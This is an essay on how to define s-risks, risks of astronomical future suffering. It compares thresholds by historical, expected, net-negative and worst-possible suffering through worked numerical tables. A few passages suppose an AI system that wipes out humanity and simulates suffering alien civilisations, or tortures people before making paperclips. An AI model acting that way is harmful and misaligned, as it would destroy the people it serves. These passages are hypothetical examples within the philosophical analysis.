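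Her more serious worry about actual effects is that trivial actions can have enormous effects. Helping a stranger cross the road slightly changes the timing of other events, which affects who is later born. One of those people might establish a permanent dictatorship a century later. Helping the stranger would then count as an existential catastrophe because it led to a huge loss. By the same reasoning, it would also be an s-risk event if the dictatorship caused enough suffering.

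Greaves considers excluding such cases by counting only harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami. But most of the harm from a permanent dictatorship comes long after the takeover, so this would also exclude the cases people care about. One could instead count only reasonably predictable effects, but then it may be simpler to use expected effects. She also thinks calling the help at the crossing a catastrophe might be odd but harmless. Nobody could have known in advance that helping was worse than not helping, so the label gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads.

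Using expected effects leads to a different problem, because an event can be evidence of suffering without causing any. In Greaves's example, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and the population still hopes to overthrow it. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship would cause a million units of suffering, a temporary one would cause none, and there is a 10% chance, on the population's evidence, that this one is permanent. Expected suffering is then 100,000 units. If people discover the truth, the discovery causes no suffering, because the dictatorship was already permanent, but expected suffering rises to a million. Measured by expected effects, the discovery therefore seems to add 900,000 units, nine times the amount originally expected.

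To avoid this, Greaves distinguishes what is likely given that an event happens from what would happen if it did. Given that people find convincing evidence that the dictatorship is permanent, it probably is. But finding the evidence would not make the dictatorship permanent, so if people were to find it, the chance of permanence would still be 10%. Calculating probabilities in this second way, which philosophers call counterfactual imaging, leaves expected suffering at 100,000 units. Likewise, when comparing S with X, the difference between a future with the event and one without it should include only the suffering that the event would cause.

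### Expected value and potential

Most definitions of existential catastrophe refer to lost potential instead of lost expected value. Greaves argues that the best interpretation of "potential" makes the two equivalent. If potential meant the value of the best future that is still possible, hardly anything would reduce it. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom. More realistically, if a global dictatorship had a 1% chance of falling, the best future would remain possible, but the takeover would still be a catastrophe because it made that future much less likely. Only a measure that uses probabilities, such as expected value, can reflect this loss.

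The same reasoning favours a benchmark based on the suffering we expect over one based on which futures are possible. If the worst future had a one in 10^30 chance yesterday and has a one in ten chance today, something terrible has happened, even though the same futures are possible on both days.

Greaves also considers defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. She rejects this because humanity does not behave well in many of the feared scenarios, including permanent dictatorship. A similar restriction would make little sense for X, because expected suffering would then leave out most of the cruelty and neglect that people worry about.

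One of Greaves's cases shows a difference between the two concepts. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than one expects to live after 2200, and their lives are unmitigated torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. Greaves's preferred definition requires a permanent loss of expected value, partly to exclude cases like this one, which she considers unrealistic. The relative definition of s-risks has no such requirement, so the torture qualifies if it is large compared with X, no matter how soon it ends. This seems the better result for a term about suffering, since the normal lives of later generations don't help the victims.

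### Suffering that people can influence

X includes only "action-relevant" suffering, so that suffering nobody can influence does not outweigh the rest. The term doesn't specify whose influence counts, but DiGiovanni's explanation refers to intelligent life from Earth, which includes people's distant descendants and any machines they build. They could have far more influence than anyone has today, so X is larger than if only present people's influence counted. For example, if people alive now can affect 10^12 units of suffering and their descendants might affect 10^18, an event that causes 10^12 units is as large as X on the narrower reading and a millionth of X on the wider one.

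"Some control" is also vague. Suppose a distant region will contain 10^18 units of suffering, and humanity has a one in a million chance of ever being able to reach it. One could count all 10^18 units, because humanity may have some control over them, or multiply them by the chance of having that control and count only 10^12. The second method seems better, because under the first, a tiny chance of reaching a large enough region could again make everything closer to us insignificant.

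Greaves needs a similar restriction, since the pleasures of aliens whom humanity will never meet are not part of what an existential catastrophe destroys. She defines the value of humanity's future as the value the world would lose if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. This is more precise than "action-relevant", but it does not work well for suffering. Suppose wild animals would suffer 100 units without humans, and we expect humans, if they survive, to reduce this to 40 but cause 50 units in other ways. Human survival would then reduce suffering by 10 units, so the corresponding value of X would be −10, and no event could be significant relative to a negative number. It makes more sense to include the 90 units that would exist if humans survived, since humans could influence all of them.

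### Infinite expected suffering

X might also be infinite, because any chance of infinite suffering would make it so. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions in a footnote that powerful agents might create new universes, or enlarge or prolong this one, in the unlikely event that physics allows it. This could increase suffering in Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form from random fluctuations. The restriction to action-relevant suffering does not exclude these possibilities, because someone from Earth would have caused the suffering.

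X can be infinite even if every possible future contains a finite amount of suffering. For example, if there is a 1/2 chance of 2 units of suffering, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end, each possibility adds one unit to the average. There are infinitely many possibilities, so the average is infinite.

If X is infinite, no finite amount of suffering is significant relative to it. A galaxy full of torture would be as insignificant as one headache. An event that caused infinite suffering would not clearly qualify either, because infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. The comparison with B works slightly better. If only one event could cause infinite suffering, B is finite for that event, so the event qualifies, but B is infinite for every other event.

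If there is a worst possible future, X can't be larger than the suffering in it, so X is finite. But extremely unlikely futures may still account for most of X. The event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings would cause 10^27 years of suffering if each of them spent a century in agony. If the future with 10^39 years of torment has a chance of one in a trillion, it adds the same amount to X. If its chance is one in a billion, it adds 10^30 years, and the suffering from the event is at most a thousandth of X. Whether the Center's own example qualifies could therefore depend on which of these two probabilities is right, and nobody knows how to tell.

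One could leave out all possibilities below some minimum probability. X would then be easier to estimate, and it would be finite if none of the remaining possibilities involved infinite suffering. But in this example, the result would depend on the minimum chosen. With a minimum of one in a million, the torment would add nothing to X, however bad it was.

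## Futures worse than nothing and futures near the worst possible

The historical total and the expected total both compare suffering only with other suffering. In a forum thread on terminology, someone who had done research on s-risks described a cutoff that also counts the good in the future. This researcher used "s-risk" for astronomical suffering that makes the future's value negative, so that an empty future would be better. Factory farming of aliens, for example, would become an s-risk once the aliens' suffering outweighed the good in all other future lives. Below that point, the researcher would call it a "catastrophic suffering risk". The person who started the thread found this odd because the name sounds worse than "suffering risk".

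80,000 Hours introduces s-risks with the historical benchmark, but adds that people who talk about them often mean outcomes worse than human extinction. The choice of definition affects how likely s-risks seem. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could well meet the historical benchmark, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself.

### Exchange rates

To decide whether a future is net-negative, one needs an exchange rate. Let h be the happiness in a future, s the suffering, and r the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. The value of the future is then:

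V = h − r × s

The future is net-negative if V is below zero, which happens when r is greater than h ÷ s, the future's break-even rate.

Take Daniel's universe, which is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. If the two are equally intense, h is 0.75 and s is 0.25:

- At a rate of 1:1, V = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the universe is better than nothing.
- At 3:1, V = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so it is exactly as good as nothing.
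- At 10:1, V = 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75, so it is worse than nothing.

Under the net-negative cutoff, two people can therefore agree on every fact about this universe and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk. The historical benchmark lets them use the same label even if their values differ. In a passage of his talk that the Center on Long-Term Risk updated in 2019, Daniel said that preventing the suffering there would be valuable on all plausible moral views, though they might differ on how important it is.

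The table applies three moral views to this universe and three other mixed futures. Gloor described the second in a 2018 essay, and Sotala described the third in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018). The happiness and suffering are again equally intense.

| Future | Break-even rate | At 1:1 | At 100:1 | If no happiness can outweigh severe suffering |
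|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter suffering, three quarters happy | 3 | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| 1% suffer greatly, 99% are very well off | 99 | Positive | Just negative | Negative |
| One galaxy in terrible pain, 500 happy galaxies | 500 | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones | 10^10 | Positive | Positive | Negative |

The assumption of equal intensity matters as much as the rate. If the suffering in Daniel's universe were ten times as intense as the happiness, s would be 2.5, and the universe would be net-negative even at a rate of 1:1. Gloor points out that there is no uniquely correct way to measure happiness against suffering, so a rate means little unless one also specifies what is being compared. Someone who says that torture is a thousand times as intense as a good meal is pleasant will reach the same verdict on every future as someone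 who says that the two are equally intense but torture matters a thousand times as much.

Many people find that the worst suffering in human life is much stronger than the best happiness. Gloor mentions a possible evolutionary explanation. Natural selection would have worked strongly against animals being able to give themselves unlimited pleasure, but less strongly against their being able to torture themselves, which they would hardly want to do anyway. If this is right, technology might one day produce happiness as intense as the worst pain, and the break-even rates of future civilisations could be higher than present experience suggests. Others think the difference lies in the nature of suffering and would remain.

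### What rates people accept

There is some evidence about how ordinary people weigh suffering against happiness. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge imaginary populations and found that, on average, they gave suffering more weight. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people would create a new world only if it had roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one.

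This figure seems to come from a pilot study with 172 participants. Participants said how many generally happy people a new world would need, alongside 10 who generally suffer, for them to push a button that creates it. The median answer was 1,000. The asymmetry was weaker in a larger study with 474 participants. The button may also have made people cautious, and someone can be reluctant to create a world without thinking it worse than nothing.

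*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies such rates to the present. It combines the asymmetry that Caviola and colleagues found with people's ratings of their own lives in the World Happiness Report, and gets a negative total for humanity. If that is right, a thousand copies of Earth would also be net-negative, and with enough time they would be an s-risk under the researcher's cutoff. But few people who give suffering extra weight in a survey would say that humanity today is worse than nothing, so the result may be a reason to distrust the survey answers or this way of applying them to real lives.

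### Three kinds of suffering outcome

Sotala and Gloor already make something like the researcher's distinction by separating vast suffering from net suffering. Besides the astronomical suffering outcomes discussed earlier, they describe net suffering outcomes, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

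Suppose lives last a century and a planet has 6 billion unhappy people and 4 billion happy ones in the first century. In each of the next nine centuries, it has 1 billion unhappy people and 9 billion happy ones. The first century is a net suffering outcome. Over the whole period, 15 billion lives are unhappy and 85 billion are happy, so it is not a pan-generational net suffering outcome.

Only the pan-generational category resembles a net-negative future, because it covers all of time. It differs in having no minimum size, so two unhappy people and one happy one would qualify if nobody else ever lived. It also counts lives regardless of how intense their happiness or suffering is. Sotala and Gloor write that classical utilitarians would want to avoid pan-generational net suffering under all circumstances, but this follows only if happy and unhappy lives are about equally intense. Six slightly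 unhappy lives at −1 each and four blissful ones at +10 each would qualify, yet they add up to +34, which a classical utilitarian would welcome.

Sotala and Gloor use the term "s-risk" for a wider class of outcomes than net suffering, and then say which outcomes in that class are worse than extinction on which views. In the interview, Sotala said that a net suffering outcome is the most obvious case of an existential risk, since a world in which most people suffer could hardly be humanity's full potential. He said that if only a small fraction suffered, the outcome might be more comparable to a catastrophic risk. People usually apply that term to disasters that kill millions, and he thought this outcome would obviously be worse.

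### Events that tip the balance

The net-negative cutoff is easier to apply to a whole future than to an event. Suppose the exchange rate between happiness and suffering is 1:1, and a future would contain 100 units of happiness and 99 of suffering. An event that adds 2 units of suffering makes this future net-negative. An event that adds 50 units of suffering to a future with 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering leaves it net-positive, although it causes 25 times as much suffering. A disaster that destroyed 2 units of happiness would also make the first future net-negative, without causing anyone to suffer.

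If the cutoff instead depended on whether the event's own effects are bad on balance, it would exclude very little. Creating 10^25 unhappy beings is bad on balance even if 10^35 happy beings exist elsewhere, because the event did not create the happy ones. Only events that cause happiness as well as suffering, such as settling a galaxy, could be excluded.

### When happiness cannot compensate

On the strictest suffering-focused views, happiness has no positive value of its own. Sotala and Gloor describe one such view, found in Epicureanism and Buddhism, on which happiness is the absence of suffering. No universe can then be better than an empty one, and every future with any suffering in it is net-negative, including the headache paradise. The net-negative requirement therefore excludes no future that contains suffering, and someone with this view is left with only the absolute threshold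 set by the word "astronomical".

Milder views deny only that happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Mogensen shows how one can arrive at such a view from premises that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. It follows, by the earlier argument about adding the same people to both sides, that a single tortured life is worse than any number of those slightly bad lives.
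3. However many happy lives one adds to the world, adding enough slightly bad lives along with them makes the world worse overall.
4. A single tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so adding it along with any number of happy lives also makes the world worse.

Step 2 assumes that, of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. Without that assumption, Mogensen can still show that some fixed number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. He suggests ten billion as a reasonable figure. By one estimate he cites, the expected number of future people is 10^28, so there would be ten billion tortured lives if one person in 10^18 had one.

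A test meant to weigh bad against good therefore becomes a fixed threshold for the number of victims, whatever the size of the future. That threshold could be lower than the historical benchmark. Ten billion people each tormented for a century would endure 10^12 years of torment, less than a third of the total time humans have lived so far. The headache future contains no tortured lives, so it need not be net-negative on this view.

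Mogensen does not claim that people should accept the conclusion. Its biggest drawback is that it seems to imply that extinction is desirable, because some future people will almost certainly have terrible lives. He notes that one could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that it may never occur, and that there may be strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which populations are best.

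Mogensen also doubts some philosophers' suggestion that the story of Omelas supports the view. Readers sympathise with the people who leave the city, but leaving does nothing for the child. He thinks those who leave object to taking part in a wrong. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a far-off country, and that the city's happiness does not depend on her suffering but would have to be destroyed to rescue her.

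Another thought experiment avoids this problem. A defender of a threshold asks readers to imagine living every life in the world themselves, first 70 years of the worst possible torture and then as much happiness as they like, and he would refuse. Nobody is using anyone else in this case, so a refusal is better evidence that the happiness does not compensate for the torture. The refusal may still reflect how much easier it is to imagine 70 years of torture than a billion years of bliss.

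A less drastic response is to reject step 3 and say that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. Mogensen describes a theory that gives each life two scores, one for important things such as autonomy and meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. The totals for trivial things matter only if the totals for important things are equal or nearly so. The choice of theory could decide whether the world is net-negative today. There are about 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish, and many wild animals die soon after birth. If their lives are slightly bad and slight harms add up without limit, their suffering could easily outweigh all the good in human lives, but it might not if there is a limit.

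On a middle view, a future with enough tortured lives is neither better nor worse than nothing, because the two are not fully comparable. Such a future is not net-negative, so it would not be an s-risk under the researcher's cutoff, even though people who hold this view would not regret it if that future never came about.

### Measuring against the worst possible future

Shulman, who raised the example of the headaches, wanted a term for futures that are near the worst case, or in which suffering is large relative to either the potential for suffering or what we might expect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's definition compares suffering with what we expect. A definition based on potential could instead require an s-risk to involve at least some fraction f of M, the most suffering that the future could physically contain.

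Like Bostrom's definition of existential risk, this cutoff compares an outcome with what was possible. It also excludes the headaches without referring to happiness, so people who weigh happiness against suffering differently can all use it.

But M is very hard to estimate. The largest future considered earlier, with ten million settled galaxies, had 10^43 minds at a time. If all of them suffered as badly as possible for a billion years, M would be 10^52 years of the worst suffering. Each input could be wrong by a large factor. If a star can support only 10^15 minds instead of 10^25, M is ten billion times smaller. If civilisation can last for a trillion years, M is a thousand times larger. Sotala and Gloor also note that technology may allow states of mind worse than any that human biology can produce, which would raise M.

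The threshold rises whenever people discover that the future could be larger or worse than they had thought. If a civilisation learned to run twice as many minds on the same energy, M would double, and an outcome just above the old threshold would fall below the new one even though its victims would suffer just as much.

The next table compares some terrible outcomes with an M of 10^52. In each, the victims suffer as badly as possible for a billion years.

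| Outcome | Years of the worst suffering | Share of M |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the reachable universe in torment | 2.5 × 10^51 | 25% |
| One galaxy in torment | 10^45 | One ten-millionth |
| 10^30 people in torment | 10^39 | 10^-13 |
| 8 billion people in torment | 8 × 10^18 | About 10^-33 |

If f is a tenth, only the first outcome qualifies. A galaxy full of torture for a billion years does not qualify, even if f is one in a million. A cutoff based on M therefore excludes futures that almost everyone would consider among the worst things that could happen. The historical benchmark has the opposite problem, since it includes futures that almost everyone would welcome, such as the one with the headaches.

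Requiring a future to be near the worst possible may even exclude one in which every mind suffers. In his 2018 essay, Gloor imagined a future in which space settlement leads to astronomical numbers of minds with little or no happiness. Of these, 90% suffer at medium intensity and 10% strongly or unbearably. Suppose they fill the reachable universe, that medium suffering is a tenth as bad as the worst possible, and that the other 10% suffer as badly as possible. The total is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, or 19% of the worst possible total, M. If "near the worst possible" means at least half of M, this future does not qualify.

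Outcomes close to M are probably also very unlikely. Gloor has written that extremely good futures seem much more likely than extremely bad ones, because people would try to bring the good ones about, whereas a very bad future requires things to go wrong in very specific ways. Daniel thought that deliberate cruelty was only a tiny part of what people should worry about. But a future near M would almost have to be deliberate, since suffering as a side effect would rarely take up most of the available resources. With a large f, the term would therefore leave out most of what the people who introduced it were worried about.

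One could choose a much smaller f, but for any given estimate of M, a fraction of M is a fixed amount of suffering, as in the original definition. With M at 10^52 and f at a tenth, the threshold is 10^51 years. If only humans count, this is about 3 × 10^38 times H, even if each of those years counts as no worse than an average year of past human life. The absolute definition with k set to that multiple would give the same results, at least until someone revised the estimate of M.

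Unlike a threshold based on expected suffering, M does not depend on probabilities. Suppose two people agree that M is 10^52 units of suffering, and each expects almost no suffering except in the worst possible future. One gives that future a chance of one in a million and so expects 10^46 units. The other gives it a chance of one in 10^20 and expects 10^32. An event that would cause 10^40 units is a millionth of what the first person expects and a hundred million times what the second expects, but both can agree that it is only 10^-12 of M. The drawback is that the worst possible future sets the standard even if nobody can think of how it could happen. The second person could not call the event an s-risk, even though preventing it would be far more important to them than preventing anything else they expect.

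### Hyperexistential risk

Some writers on AI safety use the term "hyperexistential risk" for futures worse than extinction. Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* applies it to any artificial general intelligence whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The paperclips stand for a future with nothing of value, so the comparison is with zero value, as it is for the net-negative cutoff.

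An early version of the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on s-risks concluded that some s-risks are not hyperexistential. Its example was filling the universe with mildly unhappy experiences, which it described as an s-risk but very likely not a fate worse than death.

The current version of *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, reverses this verdict. It defines s-risks as risks of "intense" suffering, which excludes the mildly unhappy universe, and replaces that example with a universe full of severe suffering. Since such a universe would probably be worse than death, the entry suggests that arguably all s-risks are hyperexistential. But the new example contains no happiness. Daniel's universe may also contain intense suffering on an astronomical scale, yet a classical utilitarian would prefer it to paperclips. So even under the revised definition,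 all s-risks are hyperexistential only if happiness cannot outweigh intense suffering.

The old verdict on the mildly unhappy universe is also questionable. It is plausible if one asks whether each being would be better off dead, since a slightly unhappy life may contain other things that make it worth living. But if one adds up happiness and suffering, this universe is worse than one of paperclips however the two are weighed, because it contains a vast amount of suffering and no happiness.

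It is less clear whether every hyperexistential risk is an s-risk, and the wiki leaves this open. Suppose a machine tormented the 8 billion people now alive for a century, then killed them and made paperclips. By Yudkowsky's definition this is a hyperexistential catastrophe, because killing everyone immediately would have been better. But with k = 1,000 it is too small to be an s-risk under the historical benchmark. The wiki's definition of hyperexistential risk avoids this mismatch by requiring fates worse than death "on an astronomical scale".

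In *Hellish existential catastrophe*, Pablo, Gertler and Leo use "hyperexistential" as a synonym for "hellish". They define a hellish existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale. A period of vast torture from which civilisation fully recovered would not qualify, although it could be an s-risk. Their definition refers to negative value in general, so the catastrophe need not involve suffering.

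### Downside risks

Gloor's term "downside risks" is broader in the same way. He gives inequality and violated preferences as examples of things other than suffering that might be bad on some moral views. In the current text of his 2018 essay, the disvalue has to be at "cosmically significant scales". This wording replaces the comparison with the past in the version that Knutsson quoted.

Suppose a government kept the people of a thousand galaxies drugged, obedient and content. Nobody would suffer, so this would not be an s-risk under any of the definitions. Someone who thinks a lack of freedom is bad in itself could still call it a downside risk and consider it a fate worse than death.

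Gloor counts only things that are bad in themselves as downside risks, not missed opportunities. Extinction is therefore not a downside risk merely because it would prevent happy lives. A downside risk also does not have to make the future net-negative. Gloor accepts that a future in which 99% of people flourish and 1% suffer greatly may be well worth bringing about on many moral views, but he still classes the suffering in it as an s-risk.

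## Which scenarios qualify under each definition

The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same futures. The numbers below are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates.

One unit of suffering is H, all the suffering on Earth so far, with insects included. The worst possible future, M, contains 10^20 units, which means agony for every being in a universe with 10^18 settled stars. That future has a chance of 1 in 10,000, and everything else adds so little that expected suffering, X, is 10^16 units. The thresholds are:

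- **Total:** at least 1,000 units of suffering
- **Severe:** at least 1,000 units of severe suffering
- **Expected:** at least 10% of X, which is 10^15 units
- **Net-negative at 1:1 or 100:1:** at least 1,000 units, and enough to outweigh the happiness at that exchange rate
- **Worst possible:** at least 1% of M, which is 10^18 units

The net-negative thresholds include a minimum size because the researcher who described that cutoff applied it only to astronomical suffering.

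Six futures cover most of the cases that people argue about:

- **Earth continues.** Life on Earth goes on as it is for another billion years. This adds about 2.5 units, of which a hundredth is severe.
- **A million Earths.** A million planets each go through a history like Earth's, again with a hundredth of the suffering severe.
- **A miserable minority.** One being in ten billion, across the whole settled universe, spends its life in agony. The others are as happy as the victims are miserable.
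- **Mild unhappiness.** Every being in the universe is slightly unhappy, which is a thousandth as bad as agony, and nobody is happy.
- **A quarter in agony.** The other three quarters of the universe are filled with equally intense happiness.
- **Agony everywhere.**

| Future | Units of suffering | Total | Severe | Expected | Net-negative, 1:1 | Net-negative, 100:1 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
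| Earth continues | 2.5 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| A million Earths | 10^6 | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Probably | No |
| A miserable minority | 10^10 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Mild unhappiness | 10^17 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A quarter in agony | 2.5 × 10^19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agony everywhere | 10^20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that a single event causes all the suffering in each future, so it makes no difference whether a definition says "bring about" or "involve". Strictly speaking, X should exclude the probability of agony everywhere when testing that scenario. Excluding it lowers the threshold, so the scenario still qualifies.

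### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions agree only about the first and last rows, and no two columns are the same.

The total, expected and worst-possible columns all measure the sum of suffering and differ only in whether the threshold is 10^3, 10^15 or 10^18 units. A future that meets the highest threshold also meets the other two. The severe and net-negative columns measure something else, so a future can qualify under one of them while another with far more suffering does not.

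The million-Earths scenario exceeds the lowest size threshold but not the other two. DiGiovanni describes how something like it could happen if people spread wildlife to other planets and did nothing about predation and disease. It would contain a million times as much suffering as Earth's entire history, but only a ten-billionth of X, because X includes a small chance of something vastly larger. At an exchange rate of 1:1, this future is net-negative only if Earth's history has been bad on balance, which people dispute. At 100:1, it is net-negative unless that history has contained a hundred times as much happiness as suffering, which few people who count wild animals would claim. It meets the severe threshold with 10,000 units, but would fail if less than a thousandth of the suffering on Earth were severe.

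The miserable minority scenario meets only the total and severe thresholds, which don't depend on how large or how happy the rest of the universe is. It fails the thresholds in the other columns because X is a million times larger, M is ten billion times larger, or there is ten billion times as much happiness.

The mild unhappiness scenario does not qualify under the severe threshold, although it contains ten million times as much suffering as the miserable minority scenario, which does. It qualifies under both net-negative thresholds because there is no happiness to weigh against the suffering. It does not qualify under the worst-possible threshold because its suffering is only 0.1% of M. If mild unhappiness were a hundredth as bad as agony instead of a thousandth, the total would be 10^18 units, exactly 1% of M, and the scenario would meet that threshold.

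Only the 1:1 exchange rate excludes the universe that is a quarter full of agony. But it counts the mildly unhappy universe as an s-risk, even though that universe has only 1/250 as much suffering, none of it severe. Many people who accept the 1:1 rate would probably still want a term that covers the first universe.

The same thresholds can make vague examples more precise. ignoranceprior and colleagues give the example of an AI system that wipes out humanity and then simulates "many" suffering alien civilisations. If each simulation contained as much suffering as Earth's history, in the same proportions of mild and severe, it would take a thousand simulations to meet the total threshold, 100,000 to meet the severe threshold, 10^15 to meet the expected threshold and 10^18 to meet the worst-possible threshold.

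### Changing the historical multiplier

The total threshold uses a multiplier, k, of 1,000. If k were 2, another billion years of ordinary life on Earth would qualify. The million Earths scenario qualifies for any k up to a million, and the miserable minority scenario for any k up to ten billion.

Whatever the value of k, if the million Earths qualify, so does the miserable minority, because the minority suffers 10,000 times as much in total. Someone might well want to include only the million Earths, since the other scenario has ten billion happy lives for each miserable one and the million Earths have nothing close to that. Of the definitions in the table, only the net-negative ones can do this, and at 1:1 they do so only for people who think Earth's history has been bad on balance.

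Setting k at 10^15 matches the expected column, and setting it at 10^18 matches the worst-possible column. No k matches the severe or net-negative columns. To match the severe column, for instance, k would have to be low enough to include the million Earths but high enough to exclude the mildly unhappy universe, which has 10^11 times as much suffering.

What counts towards H can matter more than k. 80,000 Hours gives a perpetual totalitarian dictatorship as a possible outcome worse than extinction, and MichaelA imagines a stable global regime that keeps many billions of people in slavery-like conditions for many generations. Suppose such a regime rules 10 billion people, who each suffer ten times as much per year as the average person has so far. If only humans count, H is about 3.5 × 10^12 person-years, and the suffering under the regime reaches 1,000H after about 35,000 years. If an insect's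 year counts as much as a human's, H is about 4 × 10^27, and a billion years of the regime adds up to less than a millionth of H. So people who agree about k and about what the dictatorship would be like can still disagree about whether it is an s-risk.

### Changing the forecast

If new evidence lowers the chance of agony everywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a trillion (10^-12), expected suffering falls to 10^20 × 10^-12 = 10^8 units, and 10% of that is 10^7 units.

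The miserable minority has 10^10 units, a hundred times X, so it now qualifies as an s-risk under the expected threshold. The million Earths have 10^6 units, or 1% of X, and still don't qualify. They would qualify only if the chance of agony everywhere fell to 1 in 10 trillion. The other columns don't change, because their thresholds don't depend on probabilities.

This calculation assumes that every other source of vast suffering is also extremely unlikely, since X could not otherwise be as low as 10^8 units. Even a one-in-a-million chance that a quarter of the universe ends up in agony would alone add 2.5 × 10^13 units to X, making the miserable minority insignificant again.

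Suffering in nature could also keep X high. DiGiovanni mentions that the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life. If a billion planets in each of ten million galaxies had as much animal suffering ahead of them as Earth has had so far, they would add 10^16 units, enough to restore X to its original level. Nobody knows whether any of these planets has animals, and the suffering would count only if it were action-relevant.

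A more pessimistic forecast raises the expected threshold. If agony everywhere had a 1 in 10 chance, X would be 10^19 units and the expected threshold would be 10^18, the same as the worst-possible threshold of 1% of M. The mildly unhappy universe would then no longer qualify.

### Changing the size of the future

M depends on how much of the universe people or their successors can settle. The original numbers allow at most 100 units of suffering per star. The next table uses the same limit and the same 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst future, but fewer reachable stars. It covers only the two futures whose results change.

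| Stars within reach | M | X | Suffering of the miserable minority | Is the minority above 1,000 units? | Are a million Earths at least 10% of X? | Are they at least 1% of M? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 (ten million galaxies) | 10^20 | 10^16 | 10^10 | Yes | No | No |
| 10^11 (one galaxy) | 10^13 | 10^9 | 1,000 | Exactly at the threshold | No | No |
| 10^9 | 10^11 | 10^7 | 10 | No | Exactly at the threshold | No |
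| 10^6 | 10^8 | 10^4 | 0.01 | No | Yes | Exactly at the threshold |

The miserable minority is a fixed share of the population, so it shrinks in a smaller universe, and in a small enough one it no longer meets the total or severe thresholds. The million Earths always contain a million units, so they make up a larger share of what could happen in a smaller future. If only a million stars are within reach, the million Earths take up all of them and meet every threshold except perhaps the net-negative ones.

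The results for the other futures are the same in every row. "Mild unhappiness", "a quarter in agony" and "agony everywhere" shrink at the same rate as X and M, and they stay well above 1,000 units even with a million stars.

M also depends on how intensely a mind can suffer. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts about digital minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. Most doubted that such minds would matter much within ten years of the first digital mind, but some saw no clear upper limit to what a digital mind could experience. Others questioned whether "1,000 times" is meaningful here.

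If suffering can be a thousand times as intense as the worst human agony, M rises to 10^23 units, and 1% of it is 10^21. A universe in which every being is in the worst agony a human can feel contains only 10^20 units, so it would no longer count as an s-risk under the worst-possible threshold. If the new worst case still had a chance of 1 in 10,000, X would rise to 10^19, and the mildly unhappy universe would fail the expected threshold as well. Both universes would then stop qualifying under these thresholds without any change in the suffering they contain. If intensity has no upper limit, 1% of M has no definite value.

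### How likely is an s-risk?

A single forecast can lead to very different answers to this question. Return to the original numbers and suppose, again only for illustration, that someone gives the futures these probabilities:

- Earth continues: 20%
- A million Earths: 5%
- A miserable minority: 20%
- Mild unhappiness: 0.1%
- A quarter in agony: 0.01%
- Agony everywhere: 0.01%
- Human extinction, with little further suffering: 10%

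The remaining 45% or so goes to futures with less than 1,000 units of suffering. Expected suffering comes to about 1.3 × 10^16 units, slightly above the original figure, but this doesn't change any of the results. The probability of an s-risk is the sum for all the futures that qualify:

| Threshold | Probability of an s-risk | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 25% | 2.5 times as likely |
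| Severe | 25% | 2.5 times as likely |
| Net-negative, 100:1 | 5% | Half as likely |
| Expected | 0.12% | About 80 times less likely |
| Net-negative, 1:1 | 0.11%, or 5% if Earth's history was bad on balance | About 90 times less likely, or half as likely |
| Worst possible | 0.02% | 500 times less likely |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, even though the person's beliefs about the future are the same throughout.

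For this reason, several published claims that seem to conflict are compatible. 80,000 Hours says that the likelihood of s-risks depends largely on the definition. It thinks the future could contain vastly more suffering than Earth has had so far, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. Someone with the forecast above would agree with both statements if they weighed happiness and suffering equally and thought Earth's history was good on balance. If they gave suffering 100 times as much weight as happiness, the gap in likelihood would nearly disappear.

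DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. This can be true even if other s-risks are common. In the example, the claim corresponds to the 0.02% in the last row, and it is consistent with a 25% probability of an s-risk under the historical benchmark.

Two participants in the discussion of a research agenda on s-risks disagreed because they used different definitions. One wrote that there were few plausible paths to s-risks, because an amoral AI system would have little reason to make humans suffer when it could let them die out. The other thought this was probably false under the historical definition, and gave the earlier example of a civilisation that spends 0.01% of its resources on programs that suffer. This second participant would agree that there were few paths if the term covered only futures that devote a large share of their computation to creating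 suffering. The first then said they should have referred to the biggest kinds of s-risks, with widespread optimisation for suffering.

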